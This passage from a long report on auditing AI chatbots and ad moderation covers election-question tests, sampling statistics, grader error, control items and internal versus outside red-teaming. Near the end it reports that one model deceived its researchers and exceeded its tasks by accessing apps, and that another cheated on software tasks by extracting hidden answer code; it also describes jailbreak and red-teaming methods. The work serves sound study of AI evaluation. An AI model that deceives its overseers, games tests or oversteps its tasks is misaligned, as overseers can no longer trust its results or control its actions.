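Other tests use questions that an honest user might ask and that the chatbot has no reason to refuse. The chatbot fails if its answer is wrong. Several groups tested chatbots this way with questions about voting before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. They chose ten states, partly because the election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute. After consulting current and former election officials, they wrote 15 ordinary questions for each state about topics such as registration, identification and postal voting. They added five leading questions per state that assumed a false or misleading claim, for example about voting by noncitizens.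 In June 2026 they asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 400 answers per model.

The table shows the share of ordinary questions that each model answered accurately and completely in English, and how far that share fell in Spanish.

| Model | Developer | English | Fall in Spanish, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 84% | more than 20 |
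| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 66% | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 63% | more than 20 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 61% | more than 20 |

Some errors were basic. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, and a fifth of DeepSeek's English answers relied on information from past elections.

The models handled the leading questions much better. All six usually rejected the false claim, and none endorsed it more than 4% of the time. Someone who had tested only with hostile prompts like these would have concluded that the models were fairly safe for voters. The ordinary questions revealed more problems, because a model can reject a familiar conspiracy theory and still get this year's postal ballot deadline wrong.

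In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post reporters Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six popular chatbots write guides for addresses in every county in the United States. The guides often contained errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many of the errors came from websites that appeared to be written with AI. A short list of national questions would probably have missed these mistakes, because they turn up in particular places.

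In early 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 voting questions to five AI models at a workshop. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the models correctly stated that Texas bans campaign clothing at polling places. A team of programmers might not know which questions voters ask or which answers would keep someone from voting, but election officials do.

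### How many times to ask

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt with probability *p* each time, and the auditor starts a new conversation for every try. The chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, asking 20 times instead of once raises the auditor's chance of finding the problem from 5% to 64%.

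Running the same prompt many times uncovers rare failures. It also makes it easier to mislead readers, since an auditor can ask 20 times and publish only the worst answer. Reporting the share of tries that failed for each prompt avoids this.

CCDH's ChatGPT test shows why a breakdown by prompt matters. CCDH reported harmful responses to 53% of prompts, but that figure is the share of all responses, and the researchers collected 20 for each prompt. ChatGPT could have responded harmfully every time to about 32 of the 60 prompts and never to the rest, or about half the time to every prompt. In the first case, a child's safety would depend on which question they asked, while in the second, a child who got a refusal could get a harmful response by asking the same question again.

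De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once in each language and warned that the differences between models are approximate. Grok and Muse Spark differ by seven or eight questions out of 150 in English, and another run might well reverse their order. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark is about 42 questions and is much less likely to be due to chance.

Auditors with a fixed budget have to choose between repeating prompts and trying more of them. They can learn a lot about one prompt from twenty answers to it, but nothing about the next prompt. It makes sense for a survey of voting information to cover more places, as the Post did, because each county has its own ballot. Repeats are worth more for a question about suicide methods, where a single bad answer could be disastrous.

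### Who grades the answers

In the ChatGPT test, CCDH's labellers recorded warnings separately, so an answer could carry a warning and still count as harmful. That seems right for a detailed plan with a helpline number at the top, but less clearly right for an answer that mostly discourages the user from acting and includes one risky detail.

Claude's results on violence are similarly ambiguous. It refused in 49 of 72 cases (68%) but discouraged the user in 76% of responses, according to ASIS International. If both figures cover the same 72 cases, Claude discouraged the user at least six times without refusing. Whether those responses were failures depends on what else they contained.

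The problem grew when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with "safe completions", an approach in which the model is meant to give as much help as it safely can instead of either accepting or refusing a request. CCDH tested the new model on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. CCDH's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme on children's online safety, give harmful response rates of 53% for GPT-5 and 43% for its predecessor. A model that refuses less often gives graders more borderline answers to judge, so the rubric has a larger effect on its score.

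The older model's 43% is also ten points below the rate CCDH had published for ChatGPT that summer. Different prompts or a different model version could produce a gap of that size, so rates from two tests are hard to compare even when the same group ran both.

An audit's failure rate can depend heavily on how it defines failure. In May 2026, the company Forum AI published a study that tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to a voter worried about false information.

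De la Fuente and colleagues more usefully separated incomplete answers from outdated or false ones. Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 29% fell short in some way. Just over half of those were correct but incomplete, for example because they left out a deadline. The rest, 12% of all answers, were outdated or false, and these were the ones the researchers thought could seriously mislead a voter.

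For ordinary questions, a language model compared each answer with a reference answer built from official sources and flagged possible errors, then seven analysts assigned the grades. They also re-examined 300 answers to check that their grading was consistent. For the leading questions, a language model assigned the grades alone. Analysts checked about 30 of these answers (5%) and estimated that the model had graded between 92% and 100% correctly. That is accurate enough to show that the chatbots usually rejected false claims, but not to rank them by how often they endorsed one, because the grader's error rate could be twice the highest endorsement rate it measured.

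### The app or the developer interface

Auditors like the API because a program can send the same prompt hundreds of times, each time with no chat history, and they can often choose the exact model version. Sending the prompts by hand in an app is slow, and automating the app may break the company's terms of service.

A model reached through the API may lack protections that the company builds into its own app, such as hidden instructions to the model, filters that check its answers, and special handling of sensitive topics. De la Fuente and colleagues used the API for five of their six models and acknowledged that voters using the apps might see different answers. Meta offered no comparable API for the sixth, Muse Spark, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand. Muse Spark ranked last, but the researchers say its results are not directly comparable with those of the other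 models.

Answers about elections could differ greatly between the app and the API. In October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it had added information on registration, deadlines and polling places to ChatGPT itself. The information came from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with election officials. A tester who used the same model through the API would probably not have received it, and could have blamed ChatGPT for a mistake that the app no longer made.

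A company can reasonably object when an auditor publishes API results as if they described its app, but this objection shows only that the app might do better. The Post's reporters found significant errors even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information. An app can also do worse than the API, since it may use earlier chats and adapt to the user in ways that a clean test never triggers. Other companies build products on the API, so its failures can reach the public too.

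An auditor can best answer the objection by sending some of the same prompts through both the app and the API, several times each, and reporting the rates side by side. CCDH tested ChatGPT both ways, but it held long conversations in the app and repeated a fixed list of prompts through the API, so its results don't show how much the app's safeguards changed the responses. An auditor who can test only one route should choose the one that the people in question use, which is the app for 13-year-olds and most voters.

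### Products that change during the test

States United's *AI and Elections* reports a study in which the products changed during testing. States United, an American nonprofit that works on election administration, tested ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results with common voting questions. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In a second round in January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors.

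Part of that improvement may not be real. Around 2 February, Google began to replace its written summaries of election topics with bare lists of links. The summaries had averaged about 225 words, while the new responses contained nine. A list of links contains no claims, such as a deadline, that could be marked wrong. At least 79 of the 402 responses in the second round were such lists. The researchers had also cut the number of states from six to three, which makes the two rounds harder to compare.

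The change spoiled another part of the study. The researchers had prepared an account with a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections, to test whether Google would answer such a user differently. They collected all 79 of that account's responses after the change, and every one was a list of links, so they could no longer tell how the browsing history would have affected a written summary.

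States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and the AI's answer mentioned accuracy and revenue. This is poor evidence of Google's reasons, because a chatbot can produce a plausible account of a business decision without any information about it.

Companies also keep changing their models after testing ends. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, by the company's own measure. By November, CCDH's summer figure therefore described a model that OpenAI had already replaced, and OpenAI had since revised the replacement.

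Auditors can detect unannounced changes to a model by recording the date, product and model version of every answer and running the test again. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November and collected more than 16 million answers, Fortune (2025) reported. With a record like this, researchers can date a change in a model's behaviour to within a day or so.

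Few campaign groups could pay for daily testing, but most could afford a second round after a company says it has fixed a problem. They would need new prompts as well as the old ones, because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact questions in a published report. The model may still answer when a teenager phrases the request another way.

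## What does a pass or failure rate prove?

A single approval proves that a safeguard can fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. When TikTok approved an ad telling Irish voters to vote by text message, that one result was enough to show, without statistics, that such an ad could get through. Rejections are weaker evidence, because no number of them can prove that the platform will stop the next ad.

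Audit reports usually claim more than this. They give a percentage, compare it with another platform's, and imply something about what the public sees. Companies often answer that the sample was tiny, or that further checks follow approval. Meta made both arguments in reply to the 2022 American test. Each is partly right, and some arithmetic shows how much.

### How much a small sample can establish

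Meta called the 2022 sample unrepresentative of the political ads it reviews every day. The number of ads it reviews matters less than it seems to, because the precision of a random sample from a large pool depends almost entirely on how many items auditors draw. Twenty ads drawn at random from a million are about as informative as twenty from ten thousand.

Statisticians express precision as a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval assumes that every ad has the same chance *p* of approval and that the decisions are independent. At the 95% level, it excludes any *p* so low that a result this high or higher would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and any *p* so high that a result this low or lower would be equally rare.

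TikTok approved 16 out of 16 ads in Ireland. If the true approval rate is *p*, the chance of 16 approvals in a row is *p*^16, which equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.79. The true rate was therefore at least about 79%. YouTube approved 0 out of 20 in the United States. The chance of 20 rejections in a row is (1 − *p*)^20, which equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.17, so YouTube's result is compatible with a system that approves one such ad in six. TikTok's 4 out of 8 requires adding up several binomial probabilities, which gives an interval from 16% to 84%.

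| Test | Approved | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Ireland, May 2024 | 16 of 16 | 79–100% | 81–100% |
| Facebook, South Africa, 2023 | 40 of 40 | 91–100% | 91–100% |
| TikTok, United States, September 2024 | 4 of 8 | 16–84% | 22–78% |
| Facebook, Brazil, August 2026 | 8 of 14 | 29–82% | 33–79% |
| YouTube, United States, October 2022 | 0 of 20 | 0–17% | 0–16% |
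| TikTok, United Kingdom, 2024 | 0 of 4 | 0–60% | 0–49% |

The last column uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually a little narrower than the exact interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend it as one of two good choices for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also prefer it to the exact interval, which they consider too wide in practice. The choice makes little difference for these tests. Auditors should avoid the textbook formula based on the normal distribution, which gives 16 out of 16 a margin of error of zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items.

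Meta's complaint about sample size is therefore fair against a result like 4 out of 8, but weak against 16 out of 16 or 40 out of 40. It also applies to good results, since TikTok's British pass is compatible with an approval rate above 50%. A platform would have to reject 72 ads out of 72 to bring the upper limit on its approval rate below 5%, and 368 out of 368 to bring it below 1%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes software for analysing small AI tests. The software reports no statistics on fewer than 15 items. By that standard, half the results in the table can be treated only as counts.

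The complaint that the ads were unrepresentative is harder to answer, because auditors write their ads instead of drawing them at random. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, point out that audit findings generalise only to the kinds of testers and material in the sample. The "true rate" in the table is the rate at which the platform would approve more ads written in the same way and sent from similar accounts at about the same time. It isn't the share of all election disinformation that gets through, and testing more ads of the same kind would not measure that share.

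Global Witness's blatant wording and new, unverified accounts should have made its ads easier to stop. An approval is therefore a bad sign for how the platform would review subtler ads from established advertisers, while a rejection is only mildly reassuring.

### When several decisions are really one

The intervals above assume independent decisions, but TikTok's account of the Irish test contradicts that assumption. If one moderator approved all 16 ads as a batch, Global Witness may have observed closer to one decision than 16. One approval out of one gives an exact interval from 2.5% to 100%. TikTok's explanation therefore weakens the estimate of how often it approves such ads. But it also exposes a different fault, since one person could apparently overrule the software 16 times before anybody noticed.

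Account suspensions cause the same problem for good results. X halted all 16 Irish ads and made the account "ineligible to run X Ads due to a policy violation". X may have judged every ad separately, or it may have judged one and stopped the rest because of who sent them. In 2022 YouTube rejected ten ads, later rejected the other ten, and also banned the testers' channel. If only the first ten rejections were separate decisions, the upper limit on YouTube's approval rate rises from 17% to 31%.

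Translations are another source of dependence. The 40 South African ads were ten texts in four languages, and a moderator or program that accepts a text in one language may be more likely to accept it in another. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each text and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions on them. With four versions and a correlation of 0.5, 40 ads carry as much information as 16 independent ones. If all versions of a text always get the same decision, the 40 ads carry as much as ten, and the lower limit falls from 91% to 69%, which is still a very poor result for Facebook.

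Auditors can reduce this problem by using several accounts and recording the order and time of each decision. Readers can then see how many decisions came before a suspension.

### Comparing one rate with another

In November 2024, TikTok approved three of 14 false ads in English and eight of 14 in Irish. Fisher's exact test, a common way to compare two such counts, starts by assuming that language made no difference and that the 11 approvals fell at random among the 28 ads. Under that assumption, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.12). Researchers conventionally require less than 5%, so the difference looks inconclusive.

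But Fisher's test treats the 28 ads as unrelated, when each Irish ad was a translation of an English one. Some falsehoods are easier to catch than others in any language, which obscures the effect of language. A paired test removes that variation by comparing each ad with its translation. Global Witness published enough detail to run one. TikTok approved three ads in both languages, five only in Irish and none only in English, and it stopped the other six in both.

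The nine pairs with matching outcomes contain no information about which language fared worse. In the other five, review always did worse in Irish. Five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side 2 × (1/2)^5 of the time, or 6.25%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives about 3%. The two results fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, but the conclusion shouldn't depend on which version an auditor picked. Testing more ads would settle the matter better than trying another formula. TikTok's review was probably worse in Irish, and the evidence for this is stronger than Fisher's test indicates.

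Pairing also helps interpret Facebook's odd Spanish results from 2022, when it approved two of ten ads and, two days later, five of the same ten. According to Cybersecurity for Democracy, Facebook approved two of the ads both times, one telling people to vote twice and one saying that only vaccinated people could vote in person. So three ads changed from rejected to approved and none changed the other way. Chance alone would make all three changes go the same way 25% of the time, so the difference between the two tests may not need explaining.

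Large differences show up even in small samples. TikTok approved all 16 English ads in May but only three of 14 in November. If nothing had changed, the probability of a gap this large would be less than one in 100,000 by Fisher's test. Again, though, much of the improvement might be due to a more careful colleague replacing a single moderator.

With AI models, a comparison can mislead even when the samples are large, because two tests may define failure differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one method of defeating a model's safeguards succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each prompt and needed only one to work, while the second had one attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 392 attempts will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore couldn't show which method was better.

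Grading errors can also create a difference where none exists. If a grader correctly flags a share *T* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *F* of the harmless ones, the measured failure rate is *Tα* + *F*(1 − *α*), where *α* is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail half the time and a grader that is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader's errors are mostly missed failures for the first model and mostly false alarms for the second. Auditors who use an AI grader should therefore check it against human labels separately for each model. Arawjo adds that strong overall agreement with human graders does not make an AI grader's raw scores safe for significance tests. Auditors can correct the results by having people label a random sample of answers and using that sample to estimate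 the grader's errors.

### What later moderation changes

Companies' other standard reply is that approval is only one of several checks. Suppose that advertisers submit 1,000 violating ads to a platform. Pre-publication review stops 50% of them, so 500 go live. Later moderation removes 80% of those, leaving 100. An auditor who withdraws every ad before publication will correctly report that pre-publication review has a failure rate of 50%, although only 10% of the ads escape all the checks.

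The calculation also shows why two platforms with the same approval rate may not be equally safe. A platform that reviews ads heavily at first and never again will do better in a withdrawn-ad test than one that reviews them lightly at first and heavily later.

However, the 10% understates the public's exposure, because the 400 ads removed late were public for a while. Suppose people saw each of those ads 1,000 times before removal and each surviving ad 10,000 times. That would be 1.4 million views, compared with 5 million if nobody had removed anything. Later moderation would have prevented only 72% of the views, even though it removed 80% of the live ads. Some exposure is part of the process, since two of the triggers TikTok describes for further review are a certain number of views and reports from users. An ad with the wrong polling date can mislead voters before either happens.

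The example also assumes that later moderation catches the ads that review missed as often as it catches others. That may be too generous, because ads that pass the first check are likely to be harder than average for the second. If software approved an ad because it could not read disguised spelling, the same software will probably miss it again.

To rebut a 50% approval rate, a company would have to publish the share of such ads it later removes and the number of people who see them before removal. Meta and TikTok criticized Global Witness but gave neither figure. The group's live tests, which used a harmless slogan and a correct election date, suggest that later checks can miss a banned ad, but the tests involved very few ads.

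### Evidence from ads that ran

Observational audits can fill part of this gap, because they start with ads that have already passed review. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) examined nearly 35,000 ads on Twitter, now X, to see how the company handled adult sexual content. Twitter had acted on about 63% of the violating ads. The other 37% or so had similar content but were still up two weeks after they appeared. Enforcement also differed by language. The study found extremely little moderation of ads in Japanese, although they were far more common than ads in Arabic or Indonesian.

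The two-week limit is a strength of this study, since a removal rate means little without a time period. The Tech Transparency Project instead measured removals at a single point in time. In September 2026 it reported more than 300 ads on Facebook and Instagram that contained child sexual abuse imagery, most of it made by using AI to alter a photo of a child. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) gives the number as 332 and reports that Meta had removed about half by 1 September, before the group alerted it. Some of the remaining ads may have been new, and Meta might have found them a few days later.

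Meta removed about 150 more ads within hours of the alert, but the Tech Transparency Project found dozens of ads with such imagery running over the following days. The fast clean-up shows that Meta could act once it had a list, but not that its own checks would have found the same ads.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that most of the ads had fewer than 200 impressions and that total spending on them was under $5,000. The Straits Times puts their combined reach at more than 29,000 people, or about 90 per ad. These figures are weak support for the argument that later checks limit exposure, because $5,000 spread over 332 ads is about $15 each, and an ad with a budget that small would reach few people even if nobody moderated it.

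Counts based on removal labels can also be wrong. According to the Tech Transparency Project, Meta had marked more than a hundred of the removed ads as breaches of its rules on adult content, and it changed the labels to child exploitation only after the group contacted it. Anyone using the original labels to count child abuse ads would have missed these ads.

Indicator, an investigative news site, published a larger count that month. It found at least 11,336 ads since February for "nudifiers", apps that use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the ads and took no action against 1,616. That removal rate is higher than the 80% in the invented example, but the ads still reached millions of users.

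More than half of the ads, 5,909, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta replied that criminals keep changing their tactics to get around moderation. That may explain the new advertisers, but it is a poor explanation for the ones Meta already knew about. A company's defence of layered review would be more convincing if it used what it learned in later moderation to improve the check before publication. An earlier count in 2025, which Indicator helped produce, found 4,215 ads for 15 such services, with 163 of the ads still running shortly before publication.

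None of these studies can measure an approval rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar ads they rejected. If Meta blocked a million nudifier ads, the 11,336 that got through are a small share of the total, but if it blocked only 5,000, review missed most of them. An auditor also can't apply the 85.7% to election disinformation on TikTok. A fair estimate of how many ads survive would need an approval rate and a removal rate for the same kind of ad on the same platform.

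### Why a test needs control items

A platform that rejected every ad would score perfectly on a test made up only of violating ads, though it would be useless to honest advertisers. Including compliant ads as controls would reveal the wrongful rejections.

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Matias and colleagues ran a test that consisted entirely of such items. Facebook and Google had recently restricted who could buy political ads, and Facebook had reportedly blocked ads for community centres and veterans' pages by mistake. The researchers wrote software to generate realistic ads that the new rules allowed, and volunteers posted 477 of them. Google made no mistakes. Facebook wrongly prohibited 4.2% of the ads, including 17.5% of those for government websites. The researchers found no sign of political bias in the errors.

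Because honest ads greatly outnumber violating ones, a platform that wrongly blocks only 4.2% of honest ads can still block more honest ads than violating ones. Suppose it receives 100,000 honest ads and 1,000 violating ones. It will block 4,200 honest ads, so even if it catches every violating ad, about four out of five of the ads it blocks will be honest. This is why a company can't simply tighten its review until it passes every audit.

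Good controls resemble the violating items in everything except the violation, including the type of account, format, language and time of submission. An audit also needs enough controls to estimate how often the platform refuses honest content. Amnesty International's single neutral ad in Brazil was useful because Facebook gave a reason for stopping it, but one refusal out of one is compatible with almost any rate of refusing honest ads.

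Tests of AI models sometimes accidentally include harmless prompts, which act as controls. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and found requests for advice on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged only one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy. Helpful answers to the other nine would still have counted as failures. In the original study, models answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts on the first try, and at least some of those answers were appropriate.

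### When a platform bans every political ad

TikTok's ban on political advertising makes tests of election disinformation there hard to interpret. An ad that gives a false voting date breaks one rule because it is false and another because it is about an election. If TikTok rejects the ad, the tester cannot tell which rule it enforced. The usual control, a true ad about the election, doesn't solve this because it also breaks the rules, so testers need several kinds of ad.

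| Ad | Do TikTok's rules allow it? | What a rejection would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about voting | No, for two reasons | TikTok noticed the falsehood, the subject or both |
| True statement about voting | No | TikTok noticed the subject |
| Harmful false claim about something else, such as health | No | TikTok noticed the falsehood |
| True statement about an ordinary product | Yes | TikTok refuses some honest ads |

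If TikTok stopped true and false election ads equally often, its review would probably be sorting them by subject. TikTok's explanation of the Irish result in May 2024, that its software had flagged the ads as political, is consistent with this. TikTok did not tell Global Witness that any system had recognised the ads as false.

The reason TikTok stopped a false ad matters when someone uses an ad test to predict how TikTok will treat ordinary posts, though a voter might reasonably not care. TikTok bans political ads but lets users post about politics, so only its rule against misinformation can stop a post that gives a false voting date. A review system that can detect political content but not false claims would reject the ad but let the post through. Approvals are easier to interpret, because TikTok should have stopped the ad under either rule.

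### What a report must state

A reader needs the following information to use the rate in an audit report:

- which rule each item broke, and whether it also broke another;
- how the auditors chose or wrote the items, and what wider group of items the rate is meant to describe;
- the counts behind every percentage, with a 95% interval that suits small samples;
- the outcome for each item, with translations and repeated items matched to each other;
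- how many accounts the auditors used, where they were, and whether the platform had verified them;
- the order and time of the decisions, and the point at which the platform suspended an account;
- how many items the platform never reviewed, counted separately from rejections;
- how many control items the auditors sent, and how many the system refused;
- whether the rate describes approval, publication or survival after later moderation, and how many people saw anything that ran;
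- for an observational audit, how the auditors found the ads and how long each had been public when they checked it;
- for an AI model, the number of attempts per prompt, the definition of a failure, and the grader's error rate for each model;
- any other tests the auditors ran on the same system, including those it passed.

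## How do outside audits compare with internal red-teaming?

If a company and an outside auditor each get the same forbidden ad or prompt past the same system, the company can look up why it got through and fix the fault without telling anyone. The auditor usually sees only the result but is free to publish it. The table compares the two approaches on eight points and adds invited external testing, which falls between them.

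| | Internal red-teaming | Invited external testing | Outside adversarial audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased versions, logs, hidden reasoning | Whatever the company agrees to supply | The product on sale |
| Coverage | Often thousands of attempts, on harms the company chooses | A few agreed topics, often in days or weeks | Harms the auditors choose, usually with few items |
| Realism | Often artificial, though the company also has records of real use | Often artificial, with some safeguards off | Close to what a new user meets |
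| Timing | Before and after release | Often before release | After release |
| Independence | None | Partial | Independent of the company, though auditors may have a cause to promote |
| Control of harm | Closed systems, provided the set-up works | Depends on the tester's set-up | Withdrawn ads and private chats |
| Power to force a fix | Direct, if managers agree | Advice, sometimes before release | Publicity and complaints to regulators |
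| Publication | The company decides | The company often reviews or approves the text | The auditors decide |

### Testing before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers during internal testing.

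Outside auditors normally can't stop a release, because they get the model only when the public does. When researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that ChatGPT would write a suicide plan for an account registered to a 13-year-old, children that age could already have asked it for one.

The Wall Street Journal reported the decision to cancel the model, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. A company doesn't have to announce a failed internal test, and outsiders can't repeat the test on a model they don't have, so they can't check how the cancelled model compares with the ones OpenAI released.

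Internal testing prevents harm only if managers act on the results. Staff whose managers ignore them may have less power than campaigners, who can go to the press or a regulator. But outside pressure works best on the specific items reported. Meta quickly removed the ads that the Tech Transparency Project had reported, while similar ads kept running, and only the company can change the system that let them through.

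### What the company can see

Global Witness could count TikTok's 16 approvals in Ireland, but only TikTok could look up the cause, which it said was a single moderator. The cause affects which fix will work, since a better filter won't help much if a moderator keeps approving what it flags.

A company can also measure both kinds of error, the violations it misses and the honest material it wrongly blocks. Outsiders have to estimate wrongful blocks by writing and submitting harmless control items. The company already has a record of everything it blocked, so its staff can check a random sample and count how much was harmless. The same records include the number of violating ads that review stopped, which outsiders never see.

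Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report it released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how a developer uses this information. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is on general sale and has stricter safeguards, including classifiers that screen exchanges for dangerous content. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers wrongly blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It accepted some wrongful blocks because the new model was better at hacking. An outside auditor could collect examples of harmless questions that Fable refused, but would struggle to compare them with how an earlier version behaved at launch.

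Logs are less useful for finding missed violations. A false ad that no filter, moderator or user flagged looks the same in the records as an honest one. The company has to check a sample of approved ads by hand or, as outside auditors do, submit violating ads of its own.

### Anthropic's red-teaming in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in unusual detail. The testers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 of them from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker wrote a short plan of attack, then chatted with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". After every message the assistant gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from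 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks in total.

Showing two replies per turn gave the workers twice as many chances to find a harmful one. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a four-turn conversation with two replies per turn has a 34% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, compared with 19% for a user who sees one reply per turn. A success rate from an exercise like this therefore does not measure a user's risk.

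Anthropic also used the workers' choices to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is, and then used the scores to make its assistants safer. An outside auditor can send a company a list of failures but can't train the model on them.

Anthropic assigned workers at random to assistants of three sizes and four kinds, without telling them which they had:

- a plain language model with almost no guidance;
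- a model whose prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two with the best harmlessness scores;
- a model that Anthropic had trained to earn high scores.

Only the trained assistants became harder to attack as they grew larger. The assistants that chose from 16 replies were the hardest to attack overall, but often because they were evasive. Outsiders could not have run this comparison on a commercial product, because the company sells only the version with safeguards.

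Even 38,961 attacks left gaps in coverage. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which rewarded speed, so some workers reused a template and changed a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had learned partly from code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that the trained assistant would produce abuse if someone asked it to play a malevolent character, but the workers' data contained no such attacks. Anthropic was also unsure whether its workers knew enough chemistry to judge an answer about making drugs. Outside auditors with special knowledge can fill such gaps, as the election officials did when they asked chatbots about polling-place rules.

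Grading was hard inside the company too. Three reviewers each rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues compared their ratings with the original worker's. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. So the failure rate a company reports can depend on its graders as much as the rate a campaign group reports.

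Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations that red-team their systems have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings", because the material is offensive and may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details about a company's AI. When they considered releasing their own data, they also listed the risks that people could pick out the nastiest examples and cause Anthropic bad press, that attackers could learn of unknown weaknesses in products already in use, and that someone could train a harmful model on the attacks. Anthropic released the data anyway. Some of these reasons protect the public and others protect the company, and outsiders can't tell which kind led a company to publish nothing.

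Campaign groups have the opposite incentive, to report failures, because failures attract more press coverage than passes. They don't always act on it; Global Witness, for example, reported that TikTok passed the group's test in Britain.

### Invited external testing

A company can give chosen outsiders some of the access its own staff have. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR tested the model on a series of software tasks, counting it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. It found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

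METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The post they approved included an embarrassing result, so an approval requirement doesn't always keep bad news from the public. But readers see only approved posts and can't tell how many others, if any, were rejected.

Outside auditors can also have brief access and a narrow purpose. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to assess whether the model could speed up AI research. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days and used five tasks. It warned that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own safety thresholds, and it gave no view on the model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers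 intend). A customer who learned only that METR had tested Opus 5.5 could easily assume that it had checked both compliance and alignment.

Testing early also has a disadvantage, since the model may change before release. METR (2026) published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations were from 23 September and were of a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". An outside auditor starts later but tests what customers are using.

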